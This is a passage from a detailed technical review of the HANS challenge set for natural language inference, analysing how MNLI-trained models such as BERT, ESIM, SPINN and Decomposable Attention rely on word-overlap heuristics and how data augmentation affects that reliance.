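Models trained on MNLI predict one of three labels, while HANS has two. McCoy and colleagues take the most probable label and count both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Another method is to add the probabilities of contradiction and neutral and compare the sum with the probability of entailment. The two methods disagree only when entailment is the most probable label but has a probability below 50%, for example 40% against 35% and 25%. This rarely happened, because the models almost always assigned more than 50% to a single label. Merging contradiction and neutral in the training data before fine-tuning also gave similar results.

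Since the two halves are equally large, the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each half:

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{entailment}} + A_{\text{non-entailment}}}{2}$$

Very different behavior can produce the same average.

| Behavior | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers entailment | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses between the two merged labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
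| Guesses among the three MNLI labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Never answers entailment | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that always follows a heuristic scores 50% overall, which looks like guessing. As *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) points out, such a model gets 0% on the non-entailment pairs, and only a separate score for that half reveals it. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) calls the non-entailment half the real challenge set because models usually get close to 100% on the entailment half.

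That is reasonable for models that lean toward entailment, but a model can also lean toward non-entailment. A high score on one half of the test set is therefore good evidence that a model handles word overlap well only if its score on the other half is high too. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives results for a large language model that received 32 worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. The model averaged 97.5% on the five heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap subcases but only 63.8% on the five heuristic-consistent ones, where it rejected more than a third of the valid inferences.

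Averages can also hide a change in performance on a single heuristic. The 5,000 heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap pairs (HANS-LO) most directly measure whether a model ignores word order. They make up a sixth of HANS, so a 30-point rise on HANS-LO raises the overall score by only five points.

### How well people do

McCoy and colleagues tested people to check that the pairs were not too hard. They divided HANS into 114 categories, one for each version of a template and each key word in it, and took 20 pairs from each. They aimed for five crowdworkers per pair. Each crowdworker judged 57 pairs and ten control items. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer".

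The analysis excluded anyone who missed even one control. This left 95 of the 200 participants, so the average pair has between two and three usable judgments instead of five. The excluded participants spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each item, compared with 8.9 seconds for the others, which suggests that many of them were rushing.

The remaining crowdworkers were right on 76% of the pairs. Crowdworkers from the same platform had reached 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, which shows that HANS is harder than ordinary NLI data. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS each judged one pair per category and reached 97%, with about ten mistakes in 342 judgments, so a careful reader can recover nearly all the labels.

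The distribution of errors matters more than the overall accuracy. The crowdworkers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments, whereas a reader who relied on overlap would do far better on the entailments. The exclusions can't explain this balance. The ten controls removed inattentive people, but someone who only checked for unmatched words would have passed them all, because the identical sentences have none and the negated ones contain "did not". McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are unlikely to be behind the human errors. That holds for the test as a whole, though balanced averages could still hide overlap errors in a few subcases.

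### Objections to HANS as a measuring instrument

HANS contains many sentences that few people would write, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists". Pairs from the same template differ only in a few nouns and verbs, so a model that gets one right will often get the others right. The 30,000 pairs therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) recommend test sets with more linguistic diversity.

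Repetition makes the scores less precise, but it doesn't explain why errors would fall almost entirely on one label. Similar errors occur on natural text. In one pair from the MNLI development set, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows another horse, Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. McCoy and colleagues report that all 100 of their fine-tuned BERT copies got this pair wrong. A single pair can't establish how common such errors are, so a generated test set is useful despite its odd sentences.

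More seriously, HANS may measure unfamiliarity with certain constructions as well as reliance on overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* notes that passives and adverbs like "probably" are rare in MNLI. It compares HANS with pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. On the non-entailments, BERT-base scored 12.9% on HANS but 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, a larger BERT-style model with more pretraining, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. If high overlap alone caused the errors, each model's scores on the two tests should be closer.

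But most of the high-overlap MNLI pairs probably still contain an unmatched word, and Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT does far worse on SNLI non-entailments once every word matches. Crowdworkers wrote the SNLI sentences, so the difference between nearly full and full overlap probably accounts for much of the gap. The subject-object swap also uses no rare construction, yet the first BERT model tested on HANS got every such pair wrong. The objection is more convincing for individual subcases. A model that fails on "probably" may never have learned what the word implies, so scores for each subcase are more informative than a total.

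Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a failed test reveals a limitation of the model only if the training data contained enough information to support the right generalization. Suppose a model has to learn the logical operator "if p, then q", whose truth depends on whether p and q are true. The training data are fair only if they cover all four combinations of true and false, since otherwise the model has to guess the operator's value for any missing combination.

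The 50-occurrence rule ensures that MNLI contains "believed" with both kinds of object, but not that it contains pairs in which the kind of object decides the label. A poor HANS score therefore shows how a particular trained model behaves, but doesn't prove that this type of network is incapable of the task. McCoy and colleagues say the cause could be the architecture, the training data or both.

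#### Debatable labels

Some of the passive pairs have no clear label in the three-way scheme. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the help went only one way, and the looser standard in NLI datasets allows them to call the pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because of cases like this, and the merged label is correct under either reading.

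People have the same difficulty with other NLI data. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that annotators' votes on a pair split between neutral and contradiction more often than between other labels. The correlation between votes for these two labels was only −0.08 on SNLI and −0.37 on MNLI. It would have been strongly negative if annotators had treated them as clear alternatives.

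Merging the neutral and contradiction labels into non-entailment discards information, because the score no longer shows which of the two a model predicted. It also makes the non-entailment half easier, since two of the three possible answers count as correct and random guessing among the three would score 67%. Merging therefore can't explain a very low score on that half.

#### Sentences that people also misread

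Three of the fifteen heuristic-inconsistent subcases are garden-path sentences, which people often misread too. *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* (2023) discusses the example "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers first think Anna dressed the baby, then have to revise this when they reach "played", which needs a subject. Many never fully revise it, and afterwards believe both that Anna dressed the baby and that the baby played.

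Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They showed each participant one sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and asked whether the man hunted the deer. Participants answered correctly only 13.3% of the time for this sentence type, which corresponds to NP/Z, compared with 29.7% for NP/S and 41.7% for reduced relative clauses.

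These conditions were much harsher than in the HANS experiment. The words appeared one at a time for less than half a second each, and an answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. The content also encouraged the error, because a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting the deer. HANS avoids most such hints by using interchangeable nouns. Even so, given these results, it is unreasonable to treat a model's errors on these three subcases as a failure to do what people find easy.

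People sometimes misread passives as well. *Good enough processing*, a review of research on shallow reading, describes participants who took the dog to be the biter in "The dog was bitten by the man". Here too the wrong reading is more plausible than the right one, whereas senators helping managers is no more plausible than managers helping senators.

The garden-path objection applies to 3,000 of the 15,000 heuristic-inconsistent pairs, all in the subsequence group. HANS-LO contains none of these pairs, and most of its subcases only require a reader to track who did what to whom.

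## What the first tested models did on HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable Attention compares words without regard to their order, ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) processes them in order, and SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines them along a parse tree. The fourth model, BERT-base, was the only one that started from a fully pretrained network.

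The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. "Ent." stands for the HANS pairs whose correct label is entailment and "non-ent." for the rest.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap, ent. | Subsequence, ent. | Constituent, ent. | Lexical overlap, non-ent. | Subsequence, non-ent. | Constituent, non-ent. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
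| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. BERT was 17 points more accurate than SPINN on MNLI but only 4 points more accurate on HANS as a whole (55% against 51%).

BERT's low scores depend somewhat on how it was trained. When McCoy and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels before training, BERT scored 4% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs instead of 16%, and 20% on the constituent pairs instead of 16%. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of BERT, which averaged 29% on the non-entailment half, compared with 12% for the copy in the table. Even copies trained the same way can differ widely, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

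### Why a bag-of-words model must fail

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, start from the idea that matching up words is often enough for NLI. If Bob "cannot sleep" because of the thunder, a system can conclude that he is awake by pairing "cannot sleep" with "awake", without interpreting the rest of the sentence. Their model matched the best earlier result on SNLI, 86.3%, using about a ninth as many trained weights.

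The model represents the premise as word vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the hypothesis as word vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Each vector depends only on the word it represents. The computation has three steps.

**Attend.** A small neural network $F$ transforms each vector, and the model scores how well premise word $i$ matches hypothesis word $j$:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i) \cdot F(b_j)$$

It then uses the scores to build, for each word, a weighted average of the words in the other sentence:

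$$\beta_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{e_{ik}}}\, b_j \qquad\qquad \alpha_j = \sum_{i} \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{e_{kj}}}\, a_i$$

If premise word $i$ is "judge" and the hypothesis also contains "judge", $\beta_i$ will usually be close to the vector for "judge".

**Compare.** A second network $G$ takes each word together with its counterpart from the other sentence:

$$v_{1,i} = G([a_i, \beta_i]) \qquad\qquad v_{2,j} = G([b_j, \alpha_j])$$

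**Aggregate.** The model adds up the results for each sentence, and a third network $H$ turns the two sums into a score for each label:

$$v_1 = \sum_i v_{1,i} \qquad v_2 = \sum_j v_{2,j} \qquad \hat{y} = H([v_1, v_2])$$

Now take the premise "The judge called the lawyer" and two hypotheses. One repeats the premise, and the other is "The lawyer called the judge". The second hypothesis has the same five word vectors as the first, with positions 2 and 5 exchanged. If $\pi$ is this exchange and a prime marks the quantities for the second hypothesis, then $b'_j = b_{\pi(j)}$, and the three steps give the following:

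1. $\beta'_i = \beta_i$ for every premise word, because $\beta_i$ is a sum over all hypothesis words and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.
2. $\alpha'_j = \alpha_{\pi(j)}$, because the counterpart of "judge" is the same whether "judge" is the second or the fifth word.
3. The comparison vectors for the premise are therefore unchanged, and those for the hypothesis are the same vectors in a different order. Both sums stay the same, so $v'_1 = v_1$ and $v'_2 = v_2$.

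The network $H$ receives the same input in both cases, so the swapped pair gets the same scores as the pair of identical sentences. A sentence entails itself, so a model that labels the identical pair correctly must label the swapped pair incorrectly. This holds for any weights in $F$, $G$ and $H$, so training can't change it. Parikh and colleagues also describe an optional extension that mixes each word's vector with those of other words in its sentence, depending on how far apart the words are. The proof doesn't cover that version, but the model McCoy and colleagues tested didn't use word order.

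The same limit applies to passives. The model scored 100% on the passive pairs in the entailment half of HANS and 0% on those in the non-entailment half.

Decomposable Attention has no information about word order, but that doesn't explain all of its errors. The constituent pairs mostly depend on a single word, which a bag-of-words model receives. Such a model could learn, for example, to reject entailment whenever the premise contains "unless". Yet Decomposable Attention scored only 14% on clauses inside "if" or "unless" and at most 1% on the other four constituent subcases. After retraining with HANS-like examples, it reached 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, so its design allows much better results.

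Parikh and colleagues had already noticed errors of this kind in 2016. Their model labeled the pair "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play" as entailment, as did three other models they examined. They noted that classifying this pair correctly requires information about word order.

### What word order and parse trees added

ESIM also matches words between the two sentences, but it first passes each sentence through a recurrent network that reads it in both directions. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) designed it this way in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* so that each word's vector also reflects the words around it. After the matching step, a second recurrent network processes the comparisons, and the model takes their average and maximum. The vector for "judge" can differ depending on whether the judge is calling or being called, so the first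 step of the proof above does not hold for ESIM.

ESIM could in principle tell the two sentences apart, but it scored 0% on the subject-object swap and no more than 4% on any of the fifteen non-entailment subcases. Its results were almost the same as those of the model that doesn't use word order.

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, found the same with more natural sentences. They swapped the subject and object in 971 SNLI premises and used the results as hypotheses. Decomposable Attention trained on SNLI labeled 99.7% of these pairs as entailment, and ESIM labeled 96.4% that way. People chose entailment for only 2% of a sample of 100 pairs.

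ESIM scored 76.2% on MNLI's matched development set. When trained on sentences with shuffled words, it still scored 73.7% on the same set, so learning to use word order would have gained it only about 2.5 points. Replacing its recurrent networks instead with layers that process each word separately lowered accuracy to 69.0%. The recurrent networks were therefore useful, but most of their benefit seems to have come from information about which words occur together, which shuffling leaves intact.

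Sentence structure plays a larger role in SPINN, which Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding*. The model merges neighboring words and phrases step by step until one vector represents the whole sentence. The version tested on HANS follows a parse tree given as input. For "The senator near the lawyer danced", it merges "near" with "the lawyer", merges the result with "the senator", and then adds "danced", so it never computes a vector for "the lawyer danced".

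McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be why SPINN had the best score on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, at 6%. The subcase results give this explanation little support, because SPINN scored 0% on sentences like the one about the senator, where the explanation applies most directly. Its best results were 11% on NP/Z and 9% on NP/S, two of the garden-path subcases.

SPINN also rejected more of the entailed subsequence and constituent pairs than the other models did. To correct for this, one can subtract the percentage of entailed pairs that a model rejects from the percentage of non-entailed pairs that it rejects. The result is 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart and 100 for a perfect one.

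| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ESIM | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| SPINN | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| BERT | 11 | 3 | 14 |

By this measure, SPINN has no advantage on the subsequence pairs and an advantage of only four points on the constituent pairs. This is weak support for McCoy and colleagues' interpretation that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a model with the right structure can use it.

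Besides using parse trees, SPINN differs from the other models by reducing each sentence to a single vector before comparing the two, while Decomposable Attention and ESIM match individual words. Nie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a version of ESIM that differs from the ordinary one only in reading sentences along a parse tree. It labeled 92.1% of the swapped SNLI pairs entailments, slightly fewer than ordinary ESIM. But it did slightly worse on another test, in which the two sentences attach the same adjective to different nouns, labeling 90.4% of pairs entailments compared with 85.6% for ordinary ESIM. In these experiments, a parse tree alone did little to stop a model from relying on overlap.

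### BERT's results by subcase

BERT distinguished the entailment half of HANS from the non-entailment half better than the other models did, but only in some subcases. Most non-entailment subcases for the lexical overlap and constituent heuristics have a close counterpart in the entailment half, so the scores on each pair can be compared.

| Non-entailment subcase | BERT's accuracy | Counterpart in the entailment half | BERT's accuracy |
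|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | None | |
| Passive | 0% | Passive | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | Prepositional phrase | 100% |
| Relative clause | 18% | Relative clause | 99% |
| Conjunction | 39% | Conjunction | 77% |
| Clause inside "if" or "unless" | 50% | Clause inside words such as "because" | 100% |
| Clause outside "if" or "unless" | 0% | Clause outside words such as "although" | 100% |
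| Clause under verbs such as "said" | 22% | Clause under verbs such as "remembered" | 99% |
| Disjunction ("or") | 1% | Conjunction ("and") | 100% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | 8% | Adverbs such as "certainly" | 100% |

On the five non-entailed subsequence subcases, BERT scored between 0% and 10%.

BERT's 39% on conjunctions is weaker evidence that it sometimes uses word order than its 25% on prepositional phrases. The conjunction premises have the form "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", and BERT correctly rejected inferences such as "The presidents saw the tourists" in 39% of cases. But it also rejected 23% of the valid inferences, such as "The doctors saw the tourists", so it was more inclined to reject these pairs in general and only somewhat better than chance at telling which ones were invalid. On prepositional phrases, BERT accepted all the valid inferences in the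 matching subcase.

The results for "if" and "unless" are the clearest sign that BERT learned something specific about these words. It labeled half of the clauses they introduce as not entailed, but none of the clauses introduced by words such as "because". The 50% average could mean that BERT handles some conditional words reliably and mostly fails on others.

Yet BERT always treated the other clause as entailed. It concluded from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" that the doctors resigned, though the sentence leaves this open. BERT would have been right in both subcases if it had followed a crude rule that "unless" anywhere in the premise rules out entailment. It seems to have learned a narrower rule that applies only to the clause directly after the conditional word.

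BERT's errors with verbs such as "said" partly resemble those of people. In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) asked people to read nearly 1,500 MNLI sentences in which a verb introduces a clause or an infinitive, and to judge whether the embedded statement was true. People often accepted the statement even when the verb does not strictly settle whether it is true. When told that an agency "has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", they rated the statement that it was unwilling at 1.7 on a scale from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true).

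BERT had the same tendency more strongly. Its answers also varied with the verb, the form of the embedded statement and the presence of negation, as they should. If BERT relied only on overlap, the verb would make no difference, because the embedded words all appear in the premise whichever verb is used.

### Which rule the errors imply

These scores are consistent with more than one explanation of what the models learned. A model might predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It might follow that rule with exceptions for certain words or constructions. Or it might predict entailment by default without clear evidence for another label, and its errors would then have nothing to do with overlap.

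HANS can't show whether a model follows a pure overlap rule or defaults to entailment. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so both rules label every pair as entailment. Telling them apart requires pairs with little overlap, where a model that defaults to entailment would still wrongly label many pairs as entailment.

#### The reverse bias

On SNLI pairs with little word overlap, BERT's errors lean toward non-entailment rather than entailment. Rajaee and colleagues found the same bias in RoBERTa-base. When the premise contained some, but fewer than 20%, of the hypothesis's words, RoBERTa-base correctly labeled 96.0% of the non-entailments but only 68.6% of the entailments. These results rule out the explanation that the models default to entailment regardless of overlap.

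A typical difficult pair has the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and a hypothesis that describes youthful human beings gathered around a flat surface to play a card game. The hypothesis follows from the premise, although only one of its fourteen words occurs there.

Low accuracy on such pairs doesn't by itself prove that a model uses missing overlap as a shortcut. Labeling this pair correctly requires knowing that poker is a card game, while a hypothesis about an unrelated event is easy to reject. Random guessing would also favor non-entailment, as it does on HANS. The reverse bias probably comes partly from a learned preference and partly from the difficulty of recognizing paraphrases.

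The two biases also respond differently to attempts to remove them. Rajaee and colleagues tried three methods on BERT:

- They fine-tuned it for 20 passes through the data instead of three.
- They trained it further on the MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten.
- They combined its predictions during training with those of a small, weak model, so that BERT had less to gain from shortcuts the weak model had already learned.

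The three methods raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 29% to 33%, 56% and 62%. The third also lowered accuracy on the entailment half from 99% to 72%. None of them helped much with low-overlap entailments, so a method can look successful on HANS and still leave that problem unsolved.

Models might still have a more limited default to entailment, choosing it only when a sentence is strange, as many HANS sentences are. A test by Naik and colleagues counts against this, at least for older models. They added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. They expected the word "not" to cause more wrong contradiction labels, but wrong neutral labels increased instead. The strange ending pushed the models away from entailment, as one would expect if the models treat unmatched words as evidence against it.

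BERT also had low accuracy on SNLI non-entailments with full overlap, even though crowdworkers wrote those sentences. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels, since Rajaee and colleagues note that SNLI is noisy, especially in such small groups. Still, there is no sign that more natural sentences made the task easier.

#### What counts as a match

A pure overlap rule describes Decomposable Attention and ESIM well on HANS, but other tests suggest that these older models didn't need exactly the same words to predict entailment. Naik and colleagues replaced one word in each of 1,561 sentences with its opposite, producing pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". "Hate" has no exact match in the premise, so a strict overlap rule would reject entailment. The six models they tested were right on 6% to 36% of the pairs, and on average 86% of their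 errors were wrong predictions of entailment.

A plausible explanation is that the models compare word vectors, and words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. A model may therefore treat "love" as a good enough match for "hate". Decomposable Attention made the same kind of mistake when it labeled a pair of sentences as entailment even though one said a woman closes her eyes and the other said she has her eyes open.

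#### Exceptions in BERT

BERT's results fit an overlap rule with exceptions better than one without. A rule without exceptions would give 0% accuracy in every non-entailment subcase, but BERT scored well above that in five of them. Except with conjunctions, it did so without rejecting many of the corresponding entailment pairs. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility because BERT did better on the constituent pairs than on the subsequence pairs. The heuristics are nested, so a model that followed the broader rule without exceptions should fail equally on both. They also note that the subsequence pairs, which include the garden-path sentences, may be harder.

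In four of the five subcases where BERT did best, the premise contains a word that could signal that the hypothesis doesn't follow, such as "unless", "said", "who" or "behind". The fifth has "and" and a third noun. In the subject-object swap, the premise has no such word, and the hypothesis only reverses the two nouns. BERT got none of those 1,000 pairs right, although its input included word order.

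## Whether models lack syntax or fail to use it

BERT's failure on the subject-object swap could mean that it doesn't represent who did what, or that it does but doesn't use this information when judging entailment. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, call the first possibility the representational inadequacy hypothesis and the second the missed connection hypothesis. Under the second hypothesis, BERT fails because MNLI has too few pairs that show how syntax affects the label. Each hypothesis could be right for some constructions.

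The two explanations predict different results from adding examples to the training data. If only the connection is missing, a few pairs from one construction should be enough to make BERT use its syntactic knowledge, and accuracy should also rise on other constructions. If the knowledge itself is missing, BERT has to learn each construction from scratch, so it should need many more examples, and examples of one construction should do little to improve accuracy on others.

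### What BERT encodes before fine-tuning

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, blanked out the verb in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT, without fine-tuning, preferred "is" to "are". On Wikipedia sentences with one to four misleading nouns between subject and verb, BERT-base was right 96% to 97% of the time. It was still right on 83% of nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical type, so it can't have relied only on which words usually occur together.

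McCoy and colleagues point out that subject-verb agreement requires a model to at least distinguish subjects from objects. The copy of BERT that scored 0% on the subject-object swap started from the same kind of pretrained model. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text, greatly changed what the network can represent. They conclude that BERT probably had the information and that MNLI didn't make clear how to apply it.

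The gap is just as large for other constructions. BERT-base chose the right verb form 85% of the time when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, and 84% of the time when a relative clause did. Yet it rejected only 6% of inferences like the one from "The managers near the scientist shouted" to "The scientist shouted", and only 1% of similar inferences with relative clauses.

But agreement depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. A network could pass "plural" to the verb without recording who shouted in a form that helps it compare two sentences. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for grammatical roles more directly, using probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. The researchers trained their probes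 on the vectors of 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns, then tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef".

In BERT's higher layers, the probe usually identified the subject correctly both before and after the swap. Both versions contained the same words, so the information must have come from their order. Approximate word position doesn't explain the result, because probes did no better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles when the researchers shuffled the words so that none moved more than two places.

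This information is harder to find in a vector for the whole sentence. In Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, the researchers compared BERT's opening-marker vector for sentences like these:

- "The lawyer saved the author."
- "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- "The author saved the lawyer."

BERT's vector for the original sentence was closer to the one for the swapped sentence than to the one for the passive, although the passive describes the same event. People rated the passive as more similar to the original. In a second experiment with more varied sentences, classifiers detected little evidence of these roles in any subset of the units in the sentence vectors, but they did detect it in some of BERT's attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine how much information passes between particular words.

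These results are consistent with each other if BERT encodes the roles while processing the words but represents them only weakly in the opening-marker vector, the only one the MNLI classifier uses. Fine-tuning can change what information reaches that vector, but only if the training data reward the change. The missed connection hypothesis is therefore plausible for simple active sentences, though a probe can't show that the network would use the roles if training rewarded it for doing so.

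### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

McCoy and colleagues retrained all four of their models on MNLI plus their 30,000 HANS-like pairs, which increased the training set by about 8%. None of the new pairs occurs in HANS. The table gives accuracy in percent on the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 26 | 74 | 100 |
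| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |

BERT also scored 100% on the entailment half, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4% compared with 84.1%). Decomposable Attention, which can't use word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI.

The experiment shows that BERT can learn to label these constructions, but it doesn't establish which of the two hypotheses is right. With 1,000 examples of every subcase, a model could learn each one from scratch. ESIM did as well without BERT's pretraining, so BERT's perfect score isn't evidence that pretraining had already taught it the syntax. Similarly, InferSent had learned the comparisons from added examples without doing worse on SNLI, and Dasgupta and colleagues attributed its earlier errors to the training data, not the model.

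#### Withholding subcases

The models might also have memorized the templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five experiments. In each, they left six of the thirty subcases out of the added data and tested the model on those six, so that every subcase was left out once. Each row below shows two subcases that were left out together, with BERT's accuracy before and after the other 24 were added to the training data.

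| Absent non-entailment subcase | Before | After | Absent entailment subcase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 100% | Clause taken out of a relative clause | 98% | 20% |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 97% | Prepositional phrase | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause | 18% | 84% | Relative clause | 99% | 100% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | Conjunction | 77% | 100% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 8% | Passive | 100% | 0% |
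| Clause inside "if" or "unless" | 50% | 100% | Clause inside words such as "because" | 100% | 3% |
| Clause outside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 17% | Clause outside words such as "although" | 100% | 97% |
| Clause under verbs such as "said" | 22% | 98% | Clause under verbs such as "remembered" | 99% | 43% |
| Disjunction ("or") | 1% | 44% | Conjunction ("and") | 100% | 100% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | 8% | 84% | Adverbs such as "certainly" | 100% | 96% |

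Memorized templates can't explain the result for relative clauses. BERT rejected 84% of invalid inferences such as the one from "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" to "The banker called the tourists", while accepting all the valid ones. The models without BERT's pretraining rejected almost none of the invalid inferences (0% for Decomposable Attention, 4% for ESIM and 2% for SPINN). They were trained on the same added data, so that data alone can't explain BERT's result. BERT probably gained knowledge of relative clauses from pretraining, though its different architecture could also have contributed.

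The perfect score on the subject-object swap is less impressive. ESIM and SPINN also reached 100%, and BERT's success came with errors on another subcase, where it now rejected 80% of valid inferences such as "The judges saw the athlete" from "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager". In both subcases, the hypothesis changes the order of the premise's words. BERT may have learned to reject reordered hypotheses in general, except for passives, whose valid reorderings were in its training data.

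When the added data contained only entailed passives, BERT labelled every non-entailed passive as entailment. When the data contained only non-entailed passives, it labelled every entailed passive as non-entailment, even though it had classified all of the entailed passives correctly before the data were added. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

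A similar rule explains the perfect score on clauses introduced by "if" or "unless". BERT also rejected 97% of the clauses introduced by words such as "because", even though the premise entails them. It was worse at telling the two kinds of clause apart after the augmentation than before.

Transfer to the subsequence pairs, including garden-path sentences, was uneven. Accuracy on the non-entailment subcases was 93% for relative clauses on the subject, 57% for NP/Z, 39% for prepositional phrases on the subject, 10% for NP/S and 7% for MV/RR.

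#### Transfer to comparisons

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues had written, which use a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. Many are implausible, such as a long one about whether a famous and arrogant cat is nastier than a dog with glasses in a white dress. BERT labelled all the entailments correctly whether or not it had been trained on the extra HANS-like data. On the non-entailments, the extra data raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

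McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT improved more on the short sentences because most HANS sentences are short. If so, what BERT learned depended partly on sentence length. The gain on short pairs shows that the augmentation made BERT more sensitive to word order beyond the HANS templates. BERT may still not have understood the comparisons, because the entailed hypotheses repeat the premise exactly, and a check for identical word order would separate them from the rest.

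### One transformation and a few hundred examples

Min and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took ordinary sentences from MNLI, changed them in one way and added only 101, 405 or 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training data. The largest set is about 0.3% the size of MNLI. If so few examples of one construction improve accuracy on others, BERT can hardly be learning every construction from scratch.

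They tried inversion, which swaps subject and object, and passivization, which turns an active sentence into a passive one. Each had two versions. One kept the original MNLI premise and transformed its hypothesis. The other used the original hypothesis as the premise and its transformed version as the hypothesis. For example, the second version of inversion produced the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled as non-entailment.

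This last method worked best. It raised accuracy on HANS-LO from 28% without augmentation to 46%, 71% and 73% with the three set sizes, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Inversion with the original premise reached only 44%, probably because those premises often use different words from the hypotheses, which makes the pairs less clear exceptions to the overlap heuristic. Randomly shuffled sentences with random labels had no reliable effect, so showing BERT that word order can vary was not enough.

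The next table shows the best method's results on each lexical overlap subcase, averaged over 100 fine-tuning runs without augmentation and 15 runs for each augmentation set size. The average without augmentation was 19% on the subject-object swap, which shows that the 0% scored by the first BERT model tested on HANS was unusually low.

| Subcase | Correct label | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
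|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Non-entailment | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Non-entailment | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | Non-entailment | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Clause taken out of a relative clause | Entailment | 98% | 94% | 74% | 76% |
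| Prepositional phrase | Entailment | 100% | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| Relative clause | Entailment | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| Conjunction | Entailment | 83% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Passive | Entailment | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |

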